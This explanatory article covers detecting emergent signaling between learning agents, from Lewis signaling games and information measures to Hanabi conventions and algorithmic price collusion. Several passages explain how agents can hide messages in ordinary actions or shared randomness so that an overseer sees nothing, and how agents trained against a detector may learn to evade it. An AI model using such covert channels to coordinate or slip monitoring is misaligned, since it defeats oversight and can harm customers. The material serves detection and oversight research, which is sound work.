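# Detecting emergent signaling channels between learning agents

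## What a signal between agents is, and what only looks like one

An emergent signaling channel is a route by which one learning agent's behavior regularly passes information to another, although nobody gave the agents a code or told them to communicate. The route can be a message line that a designer built for the purpose, a price, a move in a game or a choice of words. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have studied how such channels arise, often to understand where language came from. Detecting them matters in practice because agents that can inform each other can also coordinate, possibly in ways that harm customers or the people who run the agents.

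A learning agent is a program that acts, receives some measure of success and adjusts its later choices in response. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Many policies are probabilistic. For example, given the same view of the market, a pricing program might raise its price with 90% probability and otherwise hold it. An agent's private state is information that it has and the other agent lacks, such as a production cost, a playing card or a confidential finding. An overseer, either a person or another program, watches the agents and must decide whether they are coordinating. The overseer usually has only partial information. A competition authority can collect every price that two sellers post without knowing either seller's costs.

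### One game, two codes

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic signaling problem in 1969. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, break each round of his game into four steps. A sender observes the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see. The sender picks a signal from a fixed set. The receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The smallest interesting version has two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2), and both players win if the act matches the state. The signals have no meaning at first.

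Players who could talk beforehand would settle on a code, say A for state 1 and B for state 2. The opposite code would also win every round, and *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, calls it "equally reasonable". A shared choice among equally good alternatives is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of Americans driving on the right, and notes that conventions can arise and persist without explicit agreement.

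Even very crude learners can develop a signaling code. Argiento and colleagues gave the sender one urn for each state, holding one A ball and one B ball, and the receiver one urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what it has just observed and does what the ball indicates. After a win, both players return their balls and add another of the same kind; after a loss, they only return the balls. Argiento and colleagues proved that if the two states are equally likely, the share of rounds won tends to 100% with probability 1. They also proved that each of the two possible codes emerges with probability one half. The rules favor neither code, so chance events during play determine which one emerges. Hu and colleagues note that the players need not even know they are in a communication game.

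An overseer who knows the rules of the game and the learning method, and who reads a perfect transcript of the signals, therefore still has only even odds of guessing what A means. The odds worsen quickly as the number of states and signals grows. Ten states and ten signals allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one codes. The overseer also can't count on learning the code from another pair of agents. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) observes that agents trained together typically store a fixed private code in their parameters, which an agent trained separately will share only by luck.

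Hu and colleagues proved that, in games with more states and signals, the same kind of learning can settle on a flawed code in which one state has two signals and two other states share one. An overseer who looks only for a one-to-one match between states and signals could miss a channel that works most of the time.

### Two conditions

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed two conditions that separate a signal from mere behavior, one for the sender and one for the receiver.

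A sender shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. Knowing the message then improves one's guess about the observation or action, at least slightly.

Positive listening concerns the receiver. Write π(o, m) for the receiver's policy when it observes o and receives message m, and π(o, 0) for its policy when it observes the same thing and the message is blank. The receiver shows positive listening if, for at least one message, the distance between the two is greater than zero:

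‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

The distance covers all of the receiver's expected later behavior, so a delayed reaction also counts. Because o stays fixed, the comparison isolates the message's effect from everything else that might influence the receiver.

A signaling channel exists where both conditions hold repeatedly over the same route. Lowe and colleagues call their own definitions "very loose", since most agents that can communicate will satisfy them to some degree. In practice, the question is how strongly each condition holds.

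The definitions were also written for agents with a separate channel for costless messages, so applying them to prices and moves takes two adjustments. First, a price is already an action, so saying that it depends on the agent's action is uninformative. What matters is whether it depends on the agent's private state or later actions. Second, no price is equivalent to a blank message, so the natural comparison is between two different prices, with everything else the receiver observes held constant.

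Neither condition requires the sender to have intentions, which makes both easier to apply to a program. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), whose agents are also programs, sets aside definitions of communication that depend on deliberation. It works with "implicit signals", meaning the positions of agents as their teammates observe them.

### Look-alikes

Suppose two sellers raise their prices on the same morning because both have read that a harvest failed. Each price depends on what its seller observed, so positive signaling holds. But the news is a common cause of both prices. If the first seller's price were changed and the news stayed the same, the second seller would act as before, so there is no positive listening.

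The common cause can be much harder to see than a failed harvest. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions separately to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared their probabilities with the outcomes. The models exchanged no messages, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons, but could not separate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which two models from different companies, Google and Writer, with no known public link between them, agreed on 99.87% of the test questions that both got wrong. An overseer who treated matching errors as evidence of communication would therefore flag agents that had never communicated.

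A message is also not a signal if no receiver uses it. Suppose a pricing program writes a particular word to a log file before every price cut, but no other program opens the file. The word predicts the cut perfectly, but no other program learns about the cut from it. Lowe and colleagues found roughly this pattern in trained agents, whose messages predicted the sender's next action but were almost entirely ignored by receivers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, therefore warn that positive signaling does not guarantee communication, however informative the messages are.

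The difficult case is a seller that watches a rival's posted price and adapts to it. The rival's price depends on the rival's private cost, and the watcher's price changes when the rival's does. This meets both conditions for a signal, but sellers in a competitive market routinely do the same.

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. According to *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016), a behavior is a signal in the strict sense only if it evolved because of its effect on receivers and the receivers' response evolved to be affected by it. A cue meets only the second condition. A predator's height is a cue because other animals respond to it, although the predator did not grow tall to inform them. Similarly, a price that a seller sets purely to suit its own costs and customers is a cue for its rivals.

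The two conditions admit cues, so a detector built on them alone will flag ordinary competition. To exclude cues, the overseer must also determine whether the sender's behavior took its present form because of how the receiver reacts. With learning agents, the overseer could try to test this by retraining the seller among rivals that cannot see its prices and comparing its pricing before and after. The result may still be ambiguous, because a rival's reaction affects profits, and a competent seller will take that into account without trying to communicate. A cue can also become a signal. In Smit's example, dogs' bared teeth were first a cue that a bite was coming and later became a threat display.

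Competition lawyers face a version of the same problem. Under EU law, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but they may not have direct or indirect contact that is likely to influence a competitor's commercial strategy. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also object to public disclosures that signal to competitors how they should act but bring customers no clear benefit. This suggests that an overseer of software agents could ask whether anyone besides the other agents has a use for the behavior. Shoppers need to see prices, for example, but it is harder to say what they gain from a price that jumps for one second at three in the morning.

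### Emergent or instructed, covert or unnoticed

Lazaridou and Baroni call communication emergent when the agents' symbols start with no meanings or rules of use and acquire both through play. In instructed signaling, somebody gives the agents a code or tells them to signal. The two differ only in their history, so a pair of agents that learned from urns to use A for state 1 will produce the same transcripts as a pair whose programmer wrote that rule in. To tell them apart, the overseer needs training records, prompts or source code.

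Language models fit the definition less neatly because they already share a language with established meanings. They can still develop additional uses for it, such as a phrase that an agent comes to use when its private cost is high. If an operator tells two such agents to maximize their joint profit and never mentions signaling, a code that develops between them is still emergent, though the operator's instruction helped produce it.

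Signaling can also be more or less emergent. Lewis's players have to invent the meanings, but they are given their roles and a set of signals. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) removed those as well. Its simulated creatures searched a grid for food, and each had a light it could use. When the creatures began with no tendency to move or to use their lights, communication never appeared in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, though it would have helped them find food. It did evolve when they began with a tendency either to light up on food or to move toward lights. These creatures evolved by mutation and selection and did not learn, so the result applies to learning agents only by analogy. The analogy is still a concern for markets, where signaling may emerge more easily because sellers already post prices and react to each other's.

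Whether a channel is covert is separate from whether it is emergent. A channel is covert if the overseer could not recognize it as communication from the evidence available to them. If that evidence was enough to recognize it but nobody examined it, the channel is merely unnoticed.

The two-state game makes the difference exact. Suppose fair coin flips decide the state and the players have mastered one of the codes. An overseer who sees only the signals sees a random string of As and Bs, half of each. The string would look the same in what Argiento and colleagues call a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender signals by coin flip and the receiver ignores the signal. No analysis of the signals alone can separate perfect communication from none, so this overseer needs more access. For an overseer who also has the states and the acts, a few dozen rounds are enough to reveal the code. If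 that overseer never compares the signals with the states and acts, the channel goes unnoticed, and the remedy is better analysis. The players behave the same way in both cases and are not hiding anything.

### Measuring how much a signal reveals

Both conditions are matters of degree, so an overseer needs a way to measure them. The usual measures come from information theory, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) applies several of them to Lewis's game.

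Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with possible values x it is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a certainty has none. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. For states S and messages M,

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

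where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and a message. It is zero when the messages reveal nothing about the states.

Take a seller that can see whether demand is high or low, where both are equally likely and its rival cannot tell which holds. The seller raises its price 90% of the time when demand is high and 10% of the time when it is low. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

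| | Raises price | Does not raise |
|---|---|---|
| Demand high | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Demand low | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before seeing the price, the rival has 1 bit of uncertainty about demand. The seller raises its price half the time, and demand is high in 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% of those cases. After a rise, the rival's remaining uncertainty is therefore the entropy of a 90/10 split, 0.47 bits. When the price does not rise, demand is low 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is the same. The price thus reveals 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a perfect code. With 60% and 40% in place of 90% and 10%, the figure drops to 0.03 bits, so each price reveals very little when it depends only weakly on demand.

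A seller with the opposite habit, raising its price 10% of the time in high demand and 90% in low, also reveals 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the same under either convention, so it is useful to an overseer who does not know the code, though the overseer needs a record of the demand states to calculate it. Mutual information is not evidence that another agent is listening or that the seller intends to signal, since a seller might raise prices in high demand for its own reasons.

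Common causes also inflate mutual information. If two sellers both see demand and follow the 90/10 rule but never look at each other, their prices match 82% of the time, and the mutual information between those prices is about 0.32 bits. It falls to zero when calculated separately for high-demand and low-demand periods. An overseer without demand data cannot make that correction.

Other measures directly compare two probability distributions, such as the seller's pricing in high demand and in low demand. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here it is ½(|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If high and low demand are equally likely, the best guess about demand from a single price is right (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the time.

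The Kullback-Leibler distance from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

and gives the average evidence, in bits per observation, that the data come from P and not from Q when P is in fact the source. For the seller it is 2.54 bits. "Distance" is a loose word for it, because D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ (they agree here only because the two distributions mirror each other), and it becomes infinite if P allows something that Q rules out. Mutual information is itself an average of such distances, between what the receiver should believe after each message and what it believed before.

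A detector turns measurements like these into a score or a verdict, and three figures measure its performance. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Recall is the share of true cases it catches at a stated false-alarm rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random true case above a random honest one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the rival treats each price rise as an alarm for high demand, its recall is 90%, its false-alarm rate is 10% and its AUROC is 0.9. The gap between recall and false-alarm rate is 0.8, which is again the total variation distance and the largest gap any detector can achieve from a single price.

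## Signals carried by actions

In Lewis's game, the signals have no use apart from the receiver's reaction to them, but most actions do. For example, a warehouse robot drives to a shelf to fetch something, and a second robot that sees it set off can learn that the shelf is in stock.

Early research on communication between deep neural networks separated signaling from acting by giving agents a dedicated message channel. Lazaridou and Baroni describe two influential cases. Foerster and colleagues (2016) let agents exchange vectors or discrete symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues (2017) had one network look at two photographs and send a single symbol to show another network which photograph was the target.

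### Standing still as a message

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports a signal in agents' ordinary movements. The agents moved around two grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, where apples provide the reward and each agent sees only the part of the map around it. Some agents, the influencers, also earned a reward for actions that changed what another agent was about to do.

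In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was pursuing an apple, while the other agents kept wandering as they waited for apples to appear. At one point the influencer moved toward an apple that a second agent could not see, and the second agent's action probabilities changed. At another point the influencer stayed still, which indicated to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had appeared. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

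An agent can signal whether an apple is present by moving when there is one and standing still when there isn't. Any agent rewarded for collecting apples will walk toward one, so the movement alone is ordinary foraging. It becomes informative when the agent stands still in the absence of apples. Suppose an apple is present half the time and the agent always moves when there is one. If it also moves 80% of the time when there is no apple, each observation of whether it is moving gives only about 0.11 bits of information about whether an apple is present. If it never moves when there is no apple, each observation gives a full bit.

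The evidence is a case study. Jaques and colleagues inspected selected high-scoring runs and did not count how often the code arose. They also rewarded the influencer for affecting other agents' behavior, so although the code was emergent, the incentive to influence others came from the designers. It is an open question whether a reward for apples alone would have produced the same habit.

Later designs go further in reserving actions for communication. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, a 2025 paper, describes the Implicit Channel Protocol, which treats certain visible actions as encoded signals. Whenever an agent takes such an action, the environment adds it to every other agent's next observation. This guarantees that every other agent receives the signal, but real robots often cannot observe each other this perfectly.

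### What a play means in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, actions take on meanings by convention. Two to five players build a stack in each of five colors, playing cards in order from 1 to 5. As *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) explains, players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a clue, plays a card or discards one. A clue points out a partner's cards of one color or one rank and uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token, and playing a wrong card loses one of three lives.

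Clues in Hanabi are scarce, so players give them extra meaning. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) gave its program the convention that a clue about a single card means "play this card now", although the clue literally reveals only a color or a rank. A player who follows this convention can no longer point out a lone red card that isn't playable yet. Conventions can also be arbitrary. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) mentions one in which naming a certain color means that the card in a particular position is playable. An overseer who knew the rules of Hanabi but not this convention would take every clue literally and miss the message.

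Plays carry information too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that all players observe every action and can reason about why a partner took it. Suppose the table is empty and Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Ann and Ben can see that it is the red 2. No 2 is playable yet, so the clue looks pointless unless Ben, whose turn is next, holds the red 1. Ben plays his newest card, which is the usual convention here, and it is the red 1. His play scores a point and also lets Carl, who knew only that he had a 2, infer that it is red. Carl then plays it, so the team has played two cards using one hint token.

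All this depends on partners sharing the convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between two language models in a smaller version of the game, with three colors and a single life. GPT 5.2 held a yellow 1 that an earlier clue had marked as a 1. The card was useless because the team had already played another yellow 1. Gemini 3 Pro then gave a second clue about 1s, which covered both this card and a playable red 1, and predicted in its written reasoning that GPT 5.2 would play the red one. GPT 5.2 instead followed a common human convention called Good Touch, under which players give clues only about cards that will be useful. It inferred that both cards were playable and chose the yellow 1 because its clue was older. Both models understood the clue's literal meaning but differed about what a player giving it must intend.

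### The room inside a good policy

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) studies how little task reward an agent can give up when it sends a message through moves it has to make anyway. The sender receives a message and then performs an unrelated task, such as playing a video game. The receiver watches the moves and guesses the message. Together they earn the task reward, plus a bonus ζ if the guess is right.

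The paper's smallest example has two equally likely messages and three actions, which give task rewards of 4, 3 and 0 whatever the message. The pair also earns ζ if the receiver guesses the message correctly. If the sender ignores the message and always takes the first action, the receiver has to guess at random, so the pair earns 4 + ζ/2 on average. If the sender takes the first action for one message and the second for the other, the receiver always guesses correctly, and the pair earns 3.5 + ζ on average. Signaling therefore lowers the average task reward by 0.5 and is worthwhile if ζ is greater than 1.

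If the second action also earned a reward of 4, the sender could signal without losing any reward. Real tasks have many such ties. One of Sokota and colleagues' tests asks the sender to cross a 4 × 4 grid from corner to corner in at most eight moves. The 20 shortest routes all earn the same reward, so the choice among them can carry log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits without reducing it. Using the two spare moves adds hundreds more routes.

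Sokota and colleagues' method first trains a policy to do well at the task while keeping its choices as random as possible. The sender then makes those choices according to the message instead of by chance. If the policy goes left or right with equal probability, for example, the sender can go left for one message and right for another. Sokota and colleagues proved that, averaged over messages, every action keeps its original probability in every state, so the expected task reward also stays the same. An overseer who only counts lefts and rights will find nothing unusual if the messages vary, but a sender that had the same message to pass on every day would go the same way every day, and the count would show it.

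With 128 possible messages on the grid, the method was optimal or nearly optimal at both the task and transmission, while a sender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning transmitted the message correctly only slightly more than half the time, even with a perfect receiver. In Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the sender transmitted black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels without error and still achieved the maximum score. It did the same in Pong with images of 22 × 22 pixels. When the game replaced 5% of the sender's moves with random ones, the images still arrived intact and the sender won roughly 80% of its games. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) extended the approach to messages drawn from the language model GPT-2.

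Other schemes do reduce performance somewhat. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) trained a sender to encode messages in its actions while staying close to a target policy, and found some loss in control of the task.

In *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) removed the weakness that a repeated message would expose. Their sender and receiver share a stream of random numbers that nobody else has. A simplified version uses one shared coin flip per move. On heads, the sender goes left for message 0 and right for message 1, and on tails it does the reverse. The sender therefore goes left half the time whatever the message, so the mutual information between message and action is exactly zero for an overseer without the coin flips and 1 bit for the receiver, who has them. Chen and Gündüz intend the method for a benign purpose, which is to let developers mark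 their policies and recognize unauthorized copies.

In all this work, people designed the coding procedure and gave the sender and receiver what they needed to use it. The results show how much room a good policy leaves for messages. They are weak evidence that learning agents will learn to use that room without help, and Sokota and colleagues' small example suggests why they might not. If the sender first learns to take the 4-point action every time, the receiver has no reason to watch it. The sender then has no reason to vary its actions, and the pair is stuck in a babbling equilibrium.

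### Learning in front of an eavesdropper

Nobody was watching for signals while the agents in these studies trained. Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) added an eavesdropper in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*. A speaker had to make a listener understand what it was referring to without revealing this to the eavesdropper. The game has a message channel, so it bears only indirectly on signaling through actions, but it directly tests whether agents can learn to be covert.

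The agents could do this if they had either extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Training against the adversary also produced languages with fewer messages and more meanings per message. An overseer compiling a dictionary of such a language would find it hard to translate a message without knowing which of its meanings applies.

Yu and colleagues built the need for secrecy into the game, so their result concerns how agents hide when the task requires it and does not suggest that they start hiding by themselves. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) used a similar incentive, rewarding two allies by the difference between how well the listener decoded the speaker's messages and how well the adversary did. The allies' score rose when only they used an improved learning method and fell when only the adversary used it. How covert the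 messages were therefore depended partly on how well the adversary learned.

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), a network named Eve was trained to recover a secret value from other networks' transmissions. Its error was compared with that of a "Blind Eve", which saw no transmissions and knew only how common each value was. Early in training, Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's, but by the end intercepting the transmissions gave it no advantage. The same could happen to an overseer's detector that takes part in training. If the agents lose reward whenever it catches them signaling, and it eventually finds nothing, they may have stopped signaling or they may have learned to evade it.

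### Agreement without any signal

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging any signals. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, random choices succeed 1% of the time. People do much better because they tend to pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models for this ability. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The measure was the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If m_j of n players choose answer j, it is

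CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The models matched each other more often than people did when told only to pick an answer. When told to coordinate with an unknown partner, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option closed that gap. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then used an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option, which is useless when the partner sees the options in a different order.

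Another of their games looks more like dividing up a market. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of human players. The model left few disks in dispute, and its results resembled those of a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. An overseer who saw only the outcome might well suspect that the players had agreed on territories.

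Neither player saw the other's choice before making its own, which rules out positive listening, so there was no signal. Matching choices this way is tacit coordination, and an overseer can measure it by asking isolated copies of the agents the same questions. Only agreement above that baseline is evidence that information passed between the agents.

Shared expectations can help agents understand each other's signals without any prior interaction. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, asked separate copies of the model GPT-5.6 Sol to match four secret values with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers independently favored the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When a sender followed that order, a receiver that had never interacted with it identified every value from the start. When the sender used a conflicting order, the receiver got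 every value wrong at first, but feedback corrected this by the eighth round.

### Would the sender do the same unseen?

These cases suggest separating signals from other behavior by asking whether the sender would act the same way if no partner could see it. An action that would stay the same probably serves the task, while one that would change is at least partly for the partner's benefit.

Temporarily hiding the sender's actions from its partner is not enough to show whether they are signals, because a trained policy that has no information about who is watching will carry on as before. The overseer has to retrain the sender without an audience, as with the seller in the previous section, or study an agent that can respond to who is present, such as a person. According to UC Merced, Paul Smaldino and colleagues studied tweets and found that covert political signals, which allies recognize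 but outsiders easily miss, are more common when the perceived audience is politically mixed. The study compared different audiences rather than removing the audience, and people with mixed audiences may differ in other ways, but the same logic applies.

The criterion works well for several of the earlier cases. No Hanabi player would use a token on a clue no partner could see. The language models in Aharon and colleagues' tests never had an audience, so their matching answers are not signals. Without an audience, the influencer in Cleanup would still have walked to its apples, but it probably would not have stood still between them. It earned its extra reward only by affecting others, and agents without that reward kept wandering.

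Sokota and colleagues' sender goes left equally often with or without an audience. With an audience, the message rather than chance determines when it goes left, so the overseer must compare its actions with the messages to see any difference. With Chen and Gündüz's scheme, the overseer would also need the shared random numbers. The criterion still has a correct answer there, but the overseer cannot learn it from the sender's behavior.

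It is harder to apply when an action is useful both for its direct effect and as a signal. For example, Ben would have played his red 1 for the point even if Carl could not have seen it. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the receiving agents face this ambiguity too, since they must learn to tell deliberate signals from the ordinary results of a partner's activity.

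A variation on the game with two messages illustrates the difficulty. For message 1, the first action gives the sender a reward of 4 and the second gives nothing. For message 2, the first action gives 3 and the second gives 4. A correct guess by the receiver adds a bonus of 2. The best policy is to take the first action for message 1 and the second for message 2, whether or not the receiver is watching, so by the criterion the behavior is not a signal. If the second action's reward for message 2 drops from 4 to 3, the task no longer favors either action for that message. With the receiver watching, the sender should still take the second action, because the bonus alone makes it worthwhile. Either reward is enough to sustain the behavior, so removing one cannot show which of them produced it.

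The overseer can learn more by continuing to lower that payoff and retraining the sender each time. Once the payoff falls below 3, a sender without an audience earns more by switching to the first action, while a sender with an audience earns more by signaling until the payoff falls below 1. The difference of 2 points is the value of the bonus, so the test measures how much the sender will give up for its partner's reaction. The test requires control over the payoffs, which an overseer may have in a simulation but rarely has in a working market.

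## Prices as signals, and high prices without signals

Customers pay the price a seller posts, so a price always has a use apart from its effect on rivals. It can still carry a message, and people used prices this way long before software set them.

### Digits, dates and Thursdays

In 1996 and 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned mobile phone licenses for 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on all of them at once, and everyone could see every bid. US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378, both ending in Rochester's market number, for two licenses in Iowa that it had shown no interest in before and that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. It also outbid US West in Iowa, so the two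 bids cost US West nothing.

The thousands in those bids punished McLeod by raising what it had to pay in Iowa, and the last three digits identified the market that prompted the punishment. Three digits are enough to identify any of the 493 markets, which takes almost 9 bits of information, and here they added only $378 to each bid. No bidder would have had a reason to include them if its rivals could not see them.

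The code was barely hidden, since the market numbers were public. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz later found that only a small fraction of bidders commonly used codes or retaliated. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. The FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts, which left no spare digits for codes.

Airlines had a richer channel in the early 1990s, when they sent their fares every day to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and all the other airlines. A fare could come with a first ticket date some weeks ahead, so an airline could announce an increase, see whether its rivals matched it, and withdraw it before any traveler had paid it. A fare that nobody can buy yet costs the airline nothing to post, which makes it much closer to a message than to an ordinary price. Footnote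 codes could link fares on different routes, which let an airline propose a trade, such as ending a discount on one route if a rival ended its discount on another. The US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the publishing company in 1992, arguing that they were negotiating through the fare system. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and gave up most of these announcements.

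Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report each day's price the day before and keep to it for 24 hours. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of these prices and found that the market moved to a new pattern over about three years. BP, the largest chain, led with price rises and experiments until the big chains were all raising prices sharply every Thursday and then cutting them by two cents a liter a day. Profit margins rose. These were prices that drivers actually paid, with no code attached. A chain that raises its prices first loses customers for at least a day if no other chain follows, so the increase makes sense mainly as an invitation to follow.

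In each case, the sender had plans that its rivals did not know but could partly infer from its prices. It is much less clear that pricing software has similar private information to reveal.

### Sellers that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which each seller used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method from 1989. In their main experiment, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In a single round, neither seller could gain by moving alone from the competitive price of about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. Each seller chose from 15 prices covering roughly this range and remembered both prices from the previous round.

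A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the seller updates only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the new pair)

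In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 5.0, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry for the new pair of prices is 5.2. The updated entry is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to gain experience. Every choice is random at the start, and the random share falls to about 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

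Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. They stopped each one when neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, and measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit under monopoly, so competitive sellers score 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1. The learners averaged 0.85, and the figure stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

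Calvano and colleagues point out that economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. To look for such a scheme, they waited until two sellers had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the one that had cut its price returned to its own in the next round.

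The rival responded by cutting its own price. In sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival's price fell by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Both sellers then gradually returned to their earlier prices, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it by about 3% to 4%, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

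This test is also good evidence of positive listening, because the experimenters changed one price and nothing else. It is not evidence that private information passed between the sellers. Once learning is over, each seller's price is a fixed function of the last two prices, which both sellers can see. Anyone who knew the two tables could compute every later price, so each new price conveys 0 bits beyond what is already public. The sellers' pricing rules fit together because the sellers adapted to each other during training.

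Some variations of the experiment added uncertainty, but they did not give the sellers changing private information either. When demand varied at random, neither seller could see its level before setting a price, so neither had anything to reveal about it. The profit gain fell to 0.80 with small demand shocks and 0.70 with larger ones. When one seller had lower costs, those costs stayed the same throughout the session.

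### Threat or accident

The dispute over these results is mainly about whether a seller that keeps its price high could easily profit by cutting it. If so, the seller has simply failed to learn this, but if the rival would retaliate and make the cut unprofitable, the threat of retaliation keeps the price high.

Q-learning can plausibly fail in this way. Each seller updates only the entry for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices may be out of date. Suppose both sellers try high prices at the same time and do well. Each raises its estimate for the high price, while its estimate for a lower price still reflects an earlier period when the rival was charging very little. Both may then try the lower price too rarely to discover that charging it would now win most of the customers.

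*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews several papers that make versions of this argument. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that too little exploration can produce prices that look collusive. Banchio and Mantegazza traced similar outcomes to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether the algorithm also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices, which is the information the seller in the example lacks.

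Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that in an earlier study of Q-learning, sellers restricted their output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such sellers can't punish anyone or fear punishment, so their high prices look like a mistake. In the 2020 simulations, by contrast, sellers without memory made only modest gains. Sellers that cared little about the future did much worse, with a profit gain of 0.16 at δ = 0.35, of which the coarse price grid alone could explain about 0.12. But the gain rose slightly again as δ fell further, which no theory of threats predicts. Calvano and colleagues suspect this comes from a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. If so, at least a little of the extra profit in those runs is an artifact.

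After the smaller forced cuts, both sellers went below the price that the experimenters had imposed before coming back up. This is the best evidence against another objection, that prices would return to their usual level after any disturbance, with or without a threat. If prices were only returning to that level, they would not be expected to fall further first.

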